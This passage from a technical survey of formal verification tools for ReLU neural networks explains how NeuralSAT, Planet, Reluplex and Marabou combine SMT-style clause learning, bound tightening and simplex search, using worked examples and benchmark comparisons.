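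Duong and colleagues trace NeuralSAT on the same network, with x5 > 0 as the negated property. The trace starts from x5 ≤ 1 and makes x4 inactive, which gives x5 ≤ −1 and a conflict. So x4 must be active, which means x1 + x2 > 1. Then x2 is positive, so x3 is at least 0.5 and x5 is at most 0.5. These bounds do not close the state, but theory propagation uses them to fix x3 as active, and an LP solver then finds the two active phases infeasible. DeepPoly/CROWN would have closed the state before x3 had a phase. Looser bounds add one step here, and in a large network they can add many splits.

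### What an explanation is worth

If a theory solver reports only that a state is impossible, the search can stop extending that state. Clause learning also requires an explanation, which is the subset of earlier decisions that made the state impossible.

Suppose the search splits on x3 first after all, makes it active, and then makes x4 active. The bound drops to −0.5 and the state closes. To find the reason, write d3 = x3 − z3 and d4 = x4 − z4. A ReLU's output is never below its pre-activation, so both differences are always at least 0, and a neuron is active only if its difference is 0. The output becomes

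x5 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3 − d3 + d4.

An upper bound on x5 requires upper bounds on x1, x2 and d4, and a lower bound on d3. The bounds on the inputs x1 and x2 come from the query, and d3 ≥ 0 holds in either phase of x3. Only d4 ≤ 0 depends on a decision, so the explanation is "x4 is active" and doesn't include the phase of x3.

The search can now record that x4 is inactive, go back past the decision on x3, and close the remaining state. It has visited four states, counting the initial one. The explanation makes up for a bad choice of split, because without it the search could record only that x3 and x4 cannot both be active. It would then have to try x4 inactive under x3 active, and then the whole branch with x3 inactive. With DeepPoly/CROWN as its only bound, it would visit seven states, one of which never closes.

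The benefit of short clauses grows with the size of the network. In a network with 300 neurons, a clause that forbids one pair of phases rules out a quarter of all phase combinations, while one that lists thirty decisions rules out about one in a billion. If a propagator returns facts without reasons, the solver has to put every decision on the current path into the clause, which then rules out only the branch just closed.

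Derived phases need explanations too. If x4 is inactive because x3 is, and this later contributes to a conflict, the search has to trace the conflict back to the decision on x3. An explanation may use only facts that were known before the fact it explains. Otherwise two phases could each be the reason for the other, and the tracing might never end. Solvers often build an explanation only when they need it to analyze a conflict, because many derived facts never contribute to one.

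### The same ideas in SMT arithmetic

These techniques predate their use in neural network verification. By the mid-2000s, theory solvers in DPLL(T) already returned implied facts and generated explanations for them on request. *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006) gave the design for linear arithmetic that fits ReLU networks most directly.

They rewrite a formula into a fixed set of linear equations and a Boolean combination of simple bounds such as x ≤ 2 or s ≥ 6. A new variable stands for each sum that the original formula compares with a number. The equations never change during the search, and a decision only changes a variable's limit. Backtracking restores the saved limits and needs no pivots. The differences d3 and d4 above put a network into the same form, so making x4 active sets the upper limit of d4 to 0.

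This design produces explanations with almost no extra computation. Simplex reports a conflict when a variable lies below its lower limit and no other variable in its row can move to raise it. The variables with positive coefficients are then at their upper limits and those with negative coefficients at their lower limits. These limits and the violated one form the explanation, which therefore uses only one limit per variable. It is minimal because dropping any of these limits removes the contradiction in the row. Dutertre and de Moura call minimal explanations critical. They saw dramatic improvements when they compared two of their solvers that produce them, Simplics and Yices, with a predecessor that did not.

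The same rows also allow theory propagation, because constraint-level tightening may decide a bound that the Boolean search has not yet assigned. This method can miss consequences, so Dutertre and de Moura tested whether more thorough propagation would help. They ran Simplics on the real-arithmetic problems of a standard SMT collection with no propagation, with a low-computation form that avoids pivots, and with complete propagation. The form without pivots was clearly better than no propagation, and also better than complete propagation, which took too long.

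Neural networks change this trade-off because one neuron's phase can affect every later layer. Complete propagation with respect to the LP relaxation would need up to two linear programs per undecided neuron in every search state. DeepPoly/CROWN is a middle option that the older solvers lacked. It uses the layer structure to bound all neurons in one pass, without any pivots.

The interface that Dutertre and de Moura describe also allows a quick test after each new constraint to miss a conflict, as long as a slower, complete test runs later. Hybrids use this division of labour, in which bounds can serve as the quick test and simplex as the complete one.

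### Planet

In Planet, the quick test and the complete test are versions of the same linear program. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents Planet, which combines a SAT solver that searches over ReLU phases with an LP relaxation of the whole network. General SMT solvers had treated each ReLU as a separate either-or constraint, and could deduce little about the network until they had decided many of these constraints. Planet's relaxation connects all layers from the start.

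Before the search, Planet computes interval ranges and narrows them by LP-based tightening, which is enough to settle some queries. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two inputs between −2 and 2, hidden neurons a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(−x1 − x2), and output y = −a − b. The property is y > −5. Intervals allow a and b to be 4 at the same time, so they give only y ≥ −8. The upper sides of the two triangles are a ≤ (x1 + x2 + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x1 − x2 + 4)/2. Adding them cancels the inputs and gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, which proves the property. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that Planet exits on this example before it calls the SAT solver. The running example ends the same way, because its LP bound of 0 is already below 0.05.

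A harder query on the same network does need a search. Suppose the property is x5 < −0.1, so Planet must check whether x5 can reach −0.1. The LP's maximum of 0 doesn't rule this out, so the SAT solver assigns phases one at a time. For each fixed phase, Planet adds the corresponding linear constraints to the relaxation, such as x3 = 0 and z3 ≤ 0 if x3 is inactive. The LP solver then checks whether a solution remains. Planet also looks for phases that the partial assignment forces. For example, if x3 is inactive, x4 must be too. Ehlers compares this search for forced phases to unit propagation, in which a SAT solver assigns the last open variable of a clause.

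When the linear program has no solution, Planet has to find out which phases are to blame. An LP solver can report infeasibility for a state with fifty fixed phases even if three of them conflict by themselves. Ehlers uses a technique called elastic filtering to find a small conflicting subset:

1. Give every fixed phase a slack variable, which allows its constraints to fail by that amount.
2. Minimise the total slack. Because the strict constraints have no solution, at least one phase needs some.
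3. Remove the slack from phases that needed it, so that they hold strictly again, and solve the program once more.
4. Stop when no amount of slack on the remaining phases makes the program feasible. The phases that now hold strictly contain a conflict.

When x3 and x4 are both active, the smallest total slack that lets x5 reach −0.1 is 1.6, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −0.4, and all of it is on x4. Without slack on x4, the program is infeasible even if x3 can violate its phase by any amount, because an active x4 alone forces x5 ≤ −0.5. The conflict therefore involves only x4's phase, and Planet can add the clause "x4 is inactive". The SAT solver then returns to the start. With x4 inactive, x5 is at most −1, so the answer is UNSAT.

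The subset is not always the smallest possible, and each round needs another linear program. But the clause holds throughout the search, because the triangles come from the ranges in the original query. A program's infeasibility therefore depends only on the phases that Planet has added explicitly.

Planet uses both clause learning and theory propagation, in the form of its conflict clauses and inferred phases. Duong and colleagues later wrote that Planet and Reluplex sacrificed these techniques by handling the either-or constraints inside the theory solver, which is too strong a claim about Planet. Bunel and colleagues also report that both tools analyse conflicts to find combinations of splits that cannot succeed.

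Ehlers evaluated Planet on handwritten digits and on 500 queries about a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The collision network is small, with six inputs, a layer of 40 units, a max-pooling layer, a layer of 19 units and two outputs. Planet handles max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs, directly by splitting on which input is the largest. The queries came from a binary search for the largest region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same, so some lie very close to the border between SAT and UNSAT. When Bunel and colleagues reran the 500 queries, Planet was among the fastest tools, and most tools solved all of them within about ten seconds.

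Planet did worse on the deeper ACAS Xu networks. Given two hours per query on a single processor core, it solved none of the SAT queries in a set of 188. One cause is that Planet doesn't search for counterexamples early. It returns SAT only when every phase has a value and the linear program still has a solution. Yet each feasible linear program along the way yields an input that a verifier could run through the network to check whether it is a counterexample.

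### Is it all branch and bound?

Bunel and colleagues argued that Reluplex and Planet, although their developers presented them as SMT solvers, are special cases of branch and bound. They add a layer to the network so that its minimum output is negative exactly when the property fails, which turns the query into the optimisation problem of finding that minimum. Branch and bound keeps a list of subproblems. It repeatedly takes one, splits it, and computes a lower and an upper bound on the minimum of each part. The search discards any part with a positive lower bound, because that part contains no counterexample. A negative upper bound comes from an actual input, which is a counterexample, so the search ends with SAT.

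This kind of algorithm has four replaceable components. The table compares the two SMT tools with BaBSB, the strongest of the new methods that Bunel and colleagues built.

| | Reluplex | Planet | BaBSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next subproblem | no priority | no priority | the one with the worst bound |
| Split | a ReLU that needed frequent repair | any undecided ReLU | one input range, chosen by quick bounds |
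| Relaxation of a ReLU | x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ u | the triangle, built once | the triangle, rebuilt for every subproblem |
| Search for counterexamples | repairs violated ReLUs | none until all phases are fixed | random inputs |

The comparison reveals weaknesses that are easy to miss when the verifiers are described in SMT terms. Reluplex's relaxation replaces the sloping upper side of the triangle with the flat limit x ≤ u, which raises the LP bound on x5 from 0 to 1 in the running example. Planet has a tighter relaxation but keeps its original triangles after a split. When x3 is inactive, the old triangle for x4 still allows x5 to reach 0. Recomputing the ranges after the split shows that x4 is inactive too, which lowers the bound on x5 to −1.

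On the ACAS Xu queries, Reluplex had the highest success rate of the existing methods, 79.26 per cent within two hours. BaBSB solved 98.40 per cent within one hour and reached Reluplex's rate about a hundred times faster. Bunel and colleagues also tested a variant, reluBaB, that splits on phases and uses triangles, as Planet does, but rebuilds the triangles in every state. It averaged 1.69 seconds per state, against 0.0015 for Planet, but still did significantly better because the tighter bounds closed so many states.

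Two narrower comparisons support the emphasis on bounds and splits. On ACAS Xu, the Gurobi solver was much slower when an exact encoding used interval ranges instead of ranges from Planet's relaxation. The second comparison is between BaBSB and a simpler version that differs only in how it chooses the input to split on. The simpler version halves the longest range, while BaBSB computes quick bounds for every possible split and takes the best. On 20 of the queries, BaBSB's method cut the number of subproblems by a factor of ten. Splitting on phases instead of inputs made little difference, but ACAS Xu has only five inputs. For networks with many inputs, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* reports that splitting on phases is far more efficient.

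The claim that SMT solvers are branch and bound holds for the tree of cases and the way bounds prune it, but not for conflict analysis, which Bunel and colleagues themselves mention as an additional source of pruning in both tools. In their algorithm, the function that computes a lower bound receives the network and one subproblem, so its result cannot depend on what the search found elsewhere. A learned clause does come from elsewhere in the search, and it can close a state whose own bounds are too loose. One could stretch the definition to count clauses as part of the bounding method, but the method would then have a memory that the framework does not describe.

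The experiments also don't measure how much this memory helps, because Planet and reluBaB differ in more than the rebuilt triangles. Planet is a C++ program that uses the free LP solver GLPK and learns clauses. reluBaB is a Python program that uses the commercial solver Gurobi, samples inputs for counterexamples and does not learn clauses. The results suggest that on ACAS Xu, a verifier with good bounds and no learned clauses beats one with weaker bounds and learned clauses. They don't show how much learned clauses would add to good bounds, because no method in the comparison had both.

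Bound tightening is hard to combine with clause learning because the tightening that closes the most states can produce the least reusable explanations. If a verifier rebuilds its triangles after ten decisions, the new ranges are valid only under those decisions. The explanation of any conflict that follows from these ranges must include every decision that affected them, which in a deep network may be most of the ten. Planet's outdated triangles give weaker bounds, but they keep its clauses short and valid throughout the search.

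Even so, the SMT description requires a reason for each conflict and each derived phase, which the branch-and-bound description omits. These reasons let the search jump back over irrelevant decisions and restart with a different order of splits without losing what it has learned. Branch and bound instead uses the bound to measure progress. In the running example, a bound of 0.06 is nearly enough to settle the problem, but a theory solver that reports only "conflict" or "no conflict" treats it the same as a bound of 1. BaBSB compares bounds to choose both the next subproblem and its split, and NeuralSAT's splitting rule uses the same information in a DPLL(T) search.

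## How does Marabou combine simplex search with bound tightening?

Marabou grew out of Reluplex, and both search by adjusting trial values. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every neuron, changes the values that break a ReLU constraint, and fixes a phase only when such changes keep failing. Planet instead fixes phases one at a time and checks whether its linear program still has a solution. Reluplex also tightens bounds during the search, but only from one constraint at a time. Marabou added tightening over the network's layers, and version 2.0 repeats it in every search state.

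### Reluplex repairs before it splits

Katz and colleagues extended the theory of linear real arithmetic with a new constraint, x = ReLU(z). Each neuron has a variable z for its weighted sum and a variable x for its output, and simplex at first treats the two as unrelated. Once all variables are within their limits, Reluplex looks for a neuron whose values violate this constraint. It can repair the neuron by setting z to x, or by setting x to max(0, z). Either change may push another variable over its limit, so simplex has to run again.

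Their example is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and output y = p + q. The query is whether y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. All trial values start at 0.

1. The output y is too low, so simplex raises it to 0.5. To restore y = p + q, it also raises p to 0.5.
2. Now p is 0.5 but its weighted sum is still 0. Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5.
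3. The sum should equal x, so simplex raises x to 0.5.
4. The weighted sum of q should equal −x, so simplex lowers it to −0.5. The value q = 0 is correct for a negative sum.

Every constraint now holds, and the answer is SAT with x = 0.5. Reluplex did not have to split on either neuron.

In step 2 it could also have set p back to 0. That would break the output equation, and simplex might raise p again. This loop could go on forever, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each neuron and splits on a neuron when its count reaches five. Katz and colleagues found this threshold by experiment. They use splitting on demand, in which the theory solver passes a case split to the Boolean search only when necessary.

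Few neurons need a split. For the ACAS Xu property that forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, Reluplex averaged 1,240 splits per network across 42 networks. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged only 22, although each network has 300 ReLUs. The first ACAS Xu property was harder and needed about 37,000 splits for each of the 41 networks that Reluplex settled.

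After every pivot, Reluplex derives new bounds for the variable that has just moved, and every few thousand pivots it goes through all rows of the tableau to tighten bounds. Simplex implementations usually tighten bounds sparingly because of the extra computation, but Katz and colleagues judged it worthwhile because a tighter bound can fix a ReLU's phase without a split. They often observed that after splits on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed the phases of all the others.

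Reluplex also analyses conflicts between bounds. If a conflict appears after eight splits but follows from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth immediately.

Each of these bounds comes from a single tableau row or a single ReLU constraint. Reluplex doesn't use the arrangement of neurons in layers, so it cannot pass linear expressions from one layer to the next.

### Marabou adds the layers

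The first version of Marabou appeared in 2019 and kept Reluplex's cycle of simplex steps, repairs and occasional splits. It replaced GLPK, the external LP solver that Reluplex used, with its own simplex engine. Translating queries for GLPK and reading back the results had slowed Reluplex down. A standard simplex solver also tends to push variables to their bounds, but a ReLU constraint may need a value between them.

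The new version also stored the network's structure and used it for symbolic bound tightening, the method from ReluVal that expresses each neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs. Marabou started each pass from the latest bounds and phases and returned the results to the search.

The running example shows why this works better during the search than before it. Before any splits, the method gets only x5 ≤ 1. Once splits have made both neurons active, the linear expressions pass through them unchanged and give the exact bound for that case, x5 ≤ −0.5.

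The 2019 version could also divide a query by its input region. It first tried the whole query with a short time limit. If time ran out, it cut the region into parts, put them in a queue and gave each a longer limit. In the developers' experiments, each cut produced four parts, with a limit 1.5 times as long. Separate processor cores can work on different parts. Even on one core, the parts together often take less time than the original query, because bounds are tighter on smaller regions.

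The developers compared Marabou with its rivals of the time on 180 ACAS Xu queries, using four cores and a one-hour limit. Marabou was generally faster than Planet, on these and on 581 queries from two other collections, but generally slower than ReluVal. With 64 cores, Marabou outperformed ReluVal on average, and both tools solved all the ACAS Xu queries within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed. The developers concluded that Marabou needed more network-level tightening, which was ReluVal's main strength.

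### One search state in Marabou 2.0

Version 2.0, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024, has a component for this called the Network-level Reasoner. It stores the weights and connections of every layer, and runs whenever the search reaches a new state. (Marabou can usually work out the layers from the constraints.) Before the search, a preprocessor propagates bounds over all constraints, merges variables that must be equal, and removes constants. Each search state then goes through the same steps:

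1. The split that led to the state changes the limits of some variables.
2. The Network-level Reasoner starts from the current limits and computes new bounds for the neurons, layer by layer.
3. The search receives any tighter bounds at once. They may make more neurons stable, or contradict each other and close the state.
4. If the state is still open, a procedure called DeepSoI looks for values that satisfy both the linear constraints and the ReLUs. Success means SAT. If even the LP relaxation has no solution, the state closes.
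5. If DeepSoI reaches no verdict, Marabou splits on one neuron and goes back to step 1 for each half.

By default, step 2 uses DeepPoly/CROWN. The four analyses that call an external LP solver can give tighter bounds, but they take longer and add that time in every state where they run. One is LP-based tightening, and another uses mixed-integer programs, in which 0/1 variables represent undecided phases exactly. Forward-backward analysis also propagates information from the outputs towards the inputs, and iterative propagation tries to rule out individual phases.

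Marabou 2.0 can still divide a query among cores. By default, it splits the input region if the network has ten or fewer inputs, and otherwise splits on phases. It also has a portfolio mode in which every core works on the same query with a different random seed. This can help because DeepSoI makes random choices.

### Splits without new equations

Making a neuron active means requiring x = z. If the solver adds this as a new equation, the tableau gets a new row, which forces simplex to recompute it from scratch. Backtracking then requires a saved copy of the old tableau.

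Marabou 2.0 avoids this by adding a variable d and the equation d = x − z, with d ≥ 0, for each ReLU before the search begins. The previous section used two of these differences, d3 and d4, to explain conflicts. A split then changes a single limit, as in Dutertre and de Moura's design for SMT arithmetic. Setting the upper limit of d to 0 makes the neuron active. Setting the upper limit of x to 0 makes it inactive, because d then equals −z and can't be negative, so z can't be positive.

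In Wu and colleagues' measurements, splitting this way cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half. It also saves memory because the search no longer stores a whole tableau at every split.

This makes the tableau larger from the start. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) uses a small query as a teaching example, in which a network with three ReLUs takes twelve variables and seven equations. Three of the variables and three of the equations exist only for this purpose.

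### DeepSoI: a cost for broken ReLUs

A solution of the LP relaxation often violates some ReLU constraints. Reluplex repairs these one by one, but each repair can violate a linear constraint. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić et al., 2022) proposed DeepSoI, which keeps the linear constraints satisfied throughout and gives the LP solver an objective that measures how far the solution is from satisfying the ReLU constraints.

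The error of a neuron with weighted sum z and output x is the smaller of x − z and x. The first is zero in the active phase, where x = z, and the second is zero in the inactive phase, where x = 0. Neither can be negative, because the triangle relaxation includes x ≥ z and x ≥ 0. The sum of all the errors, called the sum of infeasibilities, is therefore zero exactly when every ReLU constraint holds, so any solution of the relaxation that brings this sum to zero is a real counterexample.

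A linear program can't minimise "the smaller of two terms". It can minimise the cost if DeepSoI first chooses one term for each neuron. Wu and colleagues call such a choice a phase pattern. There are 2ⁿ patterns for n undecided neurons, so DeepSoI searches among them at random:

1. Solve the relaxation, and take the phases suggested by the solution as the first pattern.
2. Minimise the cost of this pattern over the relaxation. If the minimum is zero, return SAT.
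3. Pick a neuron at random, switch to its other term, and minimise again.
4. If the cost has not risen, keep the new pattern. If it has risen by Δ, keep the pattern with probability exp(−β·Δ), and otherwise reject it.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the cost reaches zero or the number of rejections reaches a limit.

This acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for random sampling. It lets the search leave a pattern whose neighbours are all worse. In the experiments β was 10, so DeepSoI accepted a rise of 0.1 about 37 per cent of the time and a rise of 1 almost never.

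Splitting forces d or x to be zero, while a phase pattern only pushes the same variable towards zero through the cost function. Changing the pattern therefore leaves the constraints unchanged, so the LP solver can continue from its last solution.

In the running example, the true maximum of x5 is −0.5, so the query is SAT if x5 must reach −0.6 and UNSAT if it must reach −0.1. The table gives the lowest cost of each pattern, using the triangles from the original input region.

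| Term for x3 | Term for x4 | Cost if x5 ≥ −0.6 | Cost if x5 ≥ −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0 | 1.6 |
| active | inactive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| inactive | inactive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| inactive | active | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Suppose the relaxation's first solution is x1 = 1, x2 = −1, x3 = 0, x4 = 1. The weighted sums are z3 = 0, which counts as active, and z4 = −1, which is inactive. For the SAT query, this pattern has cost 0.4. Switching the term for x4 lowers the cost to 0, and the LP solver then returns a counterexample, such as x1 = 1, x2 = 2.

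For the UNSAT query, the same starting pattern has cost 0.9. Switching x3 leaves the cost unchanged, while switching x4 raises it to 1.6, which DeepSoI accepts less than once in a thousand tries. No pattern reaches zero. DeepSoI could prove UNSAT by going through all the patterns, but a large network has too many. Wu and colleagues prove that the probability of trying any given pattern approaches 1 as the random search continues, but they don't guarantee how long this takes. Marabou therefore stops after a few rejections and splits.

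### Choosing the split from the cost

Marabou uses the failed attempts to help choose which neuron to split on. Whenever DeepSoI switches a neuron's term, it records how much the cost changed in either direction. The neuron's pseudo-impact is a running average of these amounts that gives more weight to recent ones. The name is modelled on pseudo-cost branching, a similar rule in mixed-integer programming. Marabou splits on the neuron with the highest pseudo-impact because fixing it should either lower the cost, which brings the search closer to a counterexample, or raise it, which brings the search closer to UNSAT.

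In the UNSAT query above, switching x4 changes the cost by 0.7 and switching x3 doesn't change it, so the rule picks x4. This is the right choice because the Network-level Reasoner then closes both halves before DeepSoI runs again, whereas DeepPoly/CROWN would close neither half after a split on x3.

A real run would use a fixed order for the first few levels of splits, as Wu and colleagues do, because the averages are unreliable early on. Marabou's preprocessor could also settle this query without any search, since two rounds of constraint-level tightening are enough.

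Still, the cost gives an SMT-style search a measure of progress, which Planet's linear programs do not provide.

### How much DeepSoI helps

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI inside Marabou on 990 queries, 90 for each of eleven networks. The networks classify digits, small photographs or traffic signs, or estimate from a camera image how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. They have between 512 and 5,196 ReLUs. Each query ran on one core with a one-hour time limit.

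Marabou's implementation of the Reluplex procedure solved 263 of the queries, and DeepSoI solved 730. On three of the networks, the Reluplex procedure solved none of the 90 queries per network, while DeepSoI solved 71, 87 and 42. Part of the difference may come from the LP solver, because the DeepSoI runs used Gurobi by default. Reluplex's repairs change trial values inside simplex, which requires access to the solver's internals.

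The following runs allow a fairer comparison. All of them started with the same DeepPoly bounds.

| Procedure in each search state | Choice of split | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|
| LP relaxation only | estimated number of bounds tightened | 463 |
| DeepSoI | estimated number of bounds tightened | 711 |
| DeepSoI | pseudo-impact | 730 |
| greedy search over patterns | pseudo-impact | 721 |
| none: Gurobi solves an exact mixed-integer program | Gurobi's own | 673 |

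The first two rows differ only in DeepSoI, which adds 248 solved queries. Pseudo-impact adds far fewer and doesn't help on every network. It lowered the number of solved queries from 36 to 31 on one digit classifier and raised it from 80 to 89 on one taxiing network. Running both splitting rules in parallel solved 742 queries. The random acceptance rule also matters little, since a greedy search that moves to a random neighbour when stuck solved almost as many queries without it.

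Wu and colleagues also ran ERAN, a numerical verifier that runs on a CPU, and it solved 663 queries in its better configuration. ERAN solved more queries than DeepSoI when the time limit was below about 30 seconds, but fewer when it was longer. They attribute this to DeepSoI spending longer in each search state, which wastes time on easy queries where splitting immediately would be enough.

Much of the gain is on SAT queries. In a comparison on two threads, Marabou and ERAN both settled most UNSAT queries quickly, but Marabou found significantly more counterexamples. It can also improve on the results of AutoAttack, a strong tool that only looks for counterexamples. Wu and colleagues took 120 cases in which AutoAttack had found a small change to an image that fools a digit classifier. Marabou found a smaller change in 53 per cent of them, and those changes were 26 per cent smaller on average.

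### What the 2024 comparison measures

In 2024 Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, including robot navigation and image classification in haze. Each run had one core, 8 GB of memory and a one-hour limit, and Marabou 2.0 used its own simplex engine instead of Gurobi. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries (57 per cent) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35 per cent). Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

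These figures cover the whole redesign. Between the two versions, the default analysis changed to DeepPoly/CROWN, DeepSoI replaced the Reluplex procedure, splits became changes to bounds, and preprocessing became much faster. The figures don't show how much each change contributed to the speed-up. They also don't show the effect of adding network-level tightening, because the early version already had symbolic bound propagation. The lower memory use fits well with the new way of splitting, which avoids saving the tableau.

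The 2022 experiments do not isolate network-level tightening either, because every run in the table above used DeepPoly. One experiment does show what simplex adds to this tightening. Each linear program that DeepSoI solves takes simplex through new tableau rows, from which Marabou can derive bounds. In this experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the number of rejections allowed before a split, which changed the number of linear programs per state. They used Marabou's own simplex engine and split on neurons in a fixed order.

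On the UNSAT queries that all settings solved, raising the limit from one rejection to four cut the average number of search states from 12,948 to 5,586. The extra bounds are the most likely cause, because an UNSAT query has no counterexample to find and the order of splits was fixed. Wu and colleagues infer that simplex finds bounds that DeepPoly misses. The running example makes this plausible, since constraint-level tightening can start from the negated property, while DeepPoly/CROWN works only from the inputs.

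Fewer states did not always mean less time. The average was 98 seconds with a limit of one, 84 with three, 108 with four and 188 with six. Solving extra linear programs saves time up to a point, after which it takes longer than exploring the states it eliminates.

### Clause learning since 2024

According to the 2024 description of Marabou 2.0, its developers had started work on clause learning and planned to support GPUs and sequences of similar queries.

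*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a separate tool built on Marabou, adds clause learning by connecting Marabou to CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver. CaDiCaL manages the search over phases, and Marabou serves as the theory solver. When CaDiCaL fixes a phase, Marabou tightens bounds and returns any further phases that follow. It also supplies a reason for a derived phase on request, and it returns a conflict clause if the state is impossible. PICID currently handles only ReLU networks.

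The conflict clause comes from the multipliers that show a linear program to be infeasible. These combine the tableau rows into one equation that the variables' current limits cannot satisfy. PICID then checks where each limit in the contradiction came from:

- If the limit is part of the query, it adds nothing to the clause.
- If a decision set the limit, the clause receives the negation of that decision.
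- If bound tightening produced the limit, PICID repeats the analysis on the multipliers behind that bound.

As in other solvers, the analysis of a derived bound may use only bounds that came before it. The same kind of analysis produced the clause "x4 is inactive" in the previous section's running example.

Planet must solve further linear programs to find a small conflict, whereas PICID starts from multipliers the LP solver has already produced. PICID also drops derived bounds that the contradiction doesn't need, because each one could add decisions to the clause. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) had developed such a reduction for Marabou's proofs and suggested it as a basis for learning clauses.

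Isac and colleagues report that PICID significantly outperforms a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. This is encouraging for clause learning, but both tools spend time writing proofs, so the result doesn't show how much learned clauses would speed up Marabou in its ordinary mode, where it can use tightening methods without justifying each bound.

### Similar queries and GPUs

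Many applications run a verifier repeatedly on almost the same query, for example to find the largest region in which a network's answer stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives a condition for reusing clauses learned from an old query in a new one. The new query must concern the same network, and its allowed inputs and outputs must lie within those of the old query. Every counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, so a clause that holds for the old query also holds for the new one.

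In the running example, the clause "x4 is inactive" holds for every counterexample with x5 ≥ −0.1. It stays valid if the input box shrinks or if the query changes to x5 ≥ 0.05. It can fail if the box grows. For example, if x1 can reach 2, the input x1 = 2, x2 = 2 makes x4 active and gives x5 = 1. A search for the largest safe region can therefore reuse clauses when it moves to a smaller region, but not automatically when it moves to a larger one.

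It is unclear whether Marabou now has GPU support. The 2024 plan was to add it to the Network-level Reasoner, which suits GPUs because DeepPoly/CROWN consists mainly of matrix products. Isac's July 2026 tutorial covers parallel solving, splitting rules and proof production but does not mention GPUs or learned clauses. This is only weak evidence that Marabou lacks them, since the tutorial is an introduction. Even if a GPU handled step 2 of each search state, DeepSoI's linear programs would still depend on simplex pivots, which must run one after another.

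## How does NeuralSAT use bound propagation as a theory solver?

Marabou began as a simplex solver and gained network-level tightening later, whereas NeuralSAT was designed around bound propagation. It keeps the Boolean search of an SMT solver, including learned clauses and restarts, but replaces the arithmetic solver with bound propagation and a linear-programming check. Duong and colleagues compute the bounds with LiRPA, a library that produces CROWN-style linear bounds and can run on a GPU. The developers of α,β-CROWN write in their entry in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues that their verifier builds on the same library, so the two verifiers share much of their bounding code.

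NeuralSAT creates one Boolean variable per hidden ReLU, which is true if the neuron is active. The initial clauses require only that each neuron be either active or inactive, which is always the case. All information about the network is in the theory solver, and clauses that rule out any assignments appear only after the first conflict.

Before the search, NeuralSAT runs two attack algorithms, one based on random sampling and one on gradients, and returns SAT if either finds a counterexample. Otherwise it starts the search loop. Constraint propagation derives the phases that the clauses force, and the theory solver then checks the resulting search state. If the solver can't rule the state out, NeuralSAT picks another neuron, gives it a random phase and repeats the loop. If the solver rules the state out, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backtracks. NeuralSAT returns UNSAT when a conflict doesn't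 depend on any decision.

### One call of the theory solver

Duong and colleagues call the theory solver's routine Deduction. It receives the query and the phases fixed so far, and returns "false" if it can close the state:

1. It builds a linear program from the input region, the negated property and the fixed phases. The program leaves out the ReLU constraint of every undecided neuron.
2. If the program has no solution, the routine returns "false".
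3. If every neuron has a phase, the program describes the network exactly, so its solution is a counterexample and the answer is SAT.
4. Otherwise, the routine uses the linear program to narrow the range of the inputs.
5. LiRPA propagates linear bounds from the narrowed input box to all hidden neurons and outputs.
6. If the output bounds rule out the negated property, the routine returns "false".
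7. The routine compares the bounds of each undecided neuron with zero. It makes the neuron active if the lower bound is positive, and inactive if the upper bound is zero or less.

The program in step 1 is weaker than Planet's, which contains a triangle for every undecided neuron. In the running example with x4 active, Planet's program has no solution because x3 ≥ z3 keeps x5 at or below −0.5, but NeuralSAT's program has one because it doesn't limit x3. NeuralSAT's program is still necessary for completeness, because bounds over a box can leave a state open even when every neuron has a phase.

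Step 4 uses the conditions of earlier splits to tighten the bounds. In the running example, it shrinks the input box enough for step 6 to close the state with x3 inactive, as constraint-level tightening also does. Tightening the lower and upper bounds of every input takes two linear programs per input, which is ten for an ACAS Xu network and 6,144 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

Step 7 performs exhaustive theory propagation, examining every undecided neuron each time. Dutertre and de Moura found complete propagation too slow for general linear arithmetic, but it adds little work in NeuralSAT because step 5 has to bound the hidden neurons anyway. Duong and colleagues measured an average overhead of about 4 per cent and a median of 2 per cent, with outliers on large image networks.

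### Where the conflict clauses come from

NeuralSAT analyses conflicts with an implication graph. The graph records the clause and the earlier phases that forced each phase that constraint propagation derives. After a conflict, NeuralSAT works backwards through the graph and replaces derived phases with the earlier phases that forced them.

Duong and colleagues illustrate this with five neurons. The search has made neuron 5 inactive at its third decision and neuron 1 active at its sixth. Four existing clauses now apply:

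- If neuron 1 is active, so is neuron 2.
- If neuron 2 is active, so is neuron 4.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 cannot both be active.

The six decisions lead to a contradiction, and conflict analysis produces the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". Because the clause involves only two of the decisions, the search can jump back to the third decision and derive there that neuron 1 is inactive.

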